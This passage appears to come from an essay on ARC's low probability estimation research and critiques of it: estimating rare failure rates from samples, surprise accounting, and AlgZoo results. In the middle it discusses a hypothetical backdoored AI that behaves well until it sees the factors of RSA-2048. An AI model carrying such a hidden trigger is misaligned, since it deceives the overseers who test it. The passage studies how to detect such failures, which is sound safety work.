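Matolcsi's objection about real inputs concerns the step that gives heuristic estimators their advantage. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. As with the three conditions for the catastrophe flag, multiplying the three frequencies gives too low an estimate if the properties tend to occur together. Here, whether they do depends on the people who write the prompts, so studying the model's weights may not reveal it.

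ARC proposes learning about the inputs from samples, as it does for requests for homework help. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with inputs from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and a network fails when its input is above 3, which happens about 0.135% of the time. With 1,000 sampled inputs, estimating the failure rate by counting failures gives a typical error of 86% of the true rate. Using the same inputs to estimate the mean, then calculating the failure rate from a normal distribution with that mean, reduces the typical error to about 10%.

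The improvement comes from knowing the shape of the distribution. If very large inputs are more common than a normal distribution implies, the calculated rate will be too low, and 1,000 inputs may not reveal the mistake. Similarly, when Parulekar and Liu tuned their estimator, assuming normal distributions for the internal states of the language models they studied, instead of distributions with heavier tails, made the median loss about five times higher.

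Some triggers have almost no probability under any distribution that people could write down. Matolcsi repeats an example from Paul Christiano, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number with more than 600 digits. Any distribution written before anyone factors the number would give the right factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would be practically zero, so training the AI to reduce it would change nothing. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi wrote that ARC acknowledged this problem and had no proposed solution. Recognising the trigger when it arrives would avoid the need to estimate its probability, but ARC has set aside anomaly detection, its idea for doing this in trained models.

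### Networks that training has shaped

Matolcsi's biggest worry was that low probability estimation might not work at all. He gave the example of prompting ChatGPT with ten random words and estimating how often it would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he thought nobody could estimate their total probability. ARC usually responded that its estimates only had to be as good as what the model "knows", but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what this meant.

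ARC has since given a bolder answer. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about outside data would remain unexplained. This answer is easier to test than the earlier one, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a self-contained problem by calling the result a brute fact about the world.

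The tests on trained networks have not gone well so far. ARC more or less fully understands the network with 32 parameters, but not the one with 432, which only has to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. Both come from AlgZoo, which Hilton described in January 2026. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks.

ARC judges whether a network is fully understood by surprise accounting. This method counts, in bits, how surprising the network's accuracy remains given an explanation, and adds anything surprising in the explanation's own calculations. For full understanding, the total must be as small as the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Matching the accuracy of sampling is generally an easier goal, but Hilton wrote that even this would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger networks in AlgZoo,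 including the one with 432 parameters.

*A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that continued failure to find good small examples of turning structure into advice would be "a huge red flag". The results on wide random networks weaken Matolcsi's complaint that ARC had almost no results on rare events. But his doubts about trained networks still seem justified, because a network that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers is too hard to explain.
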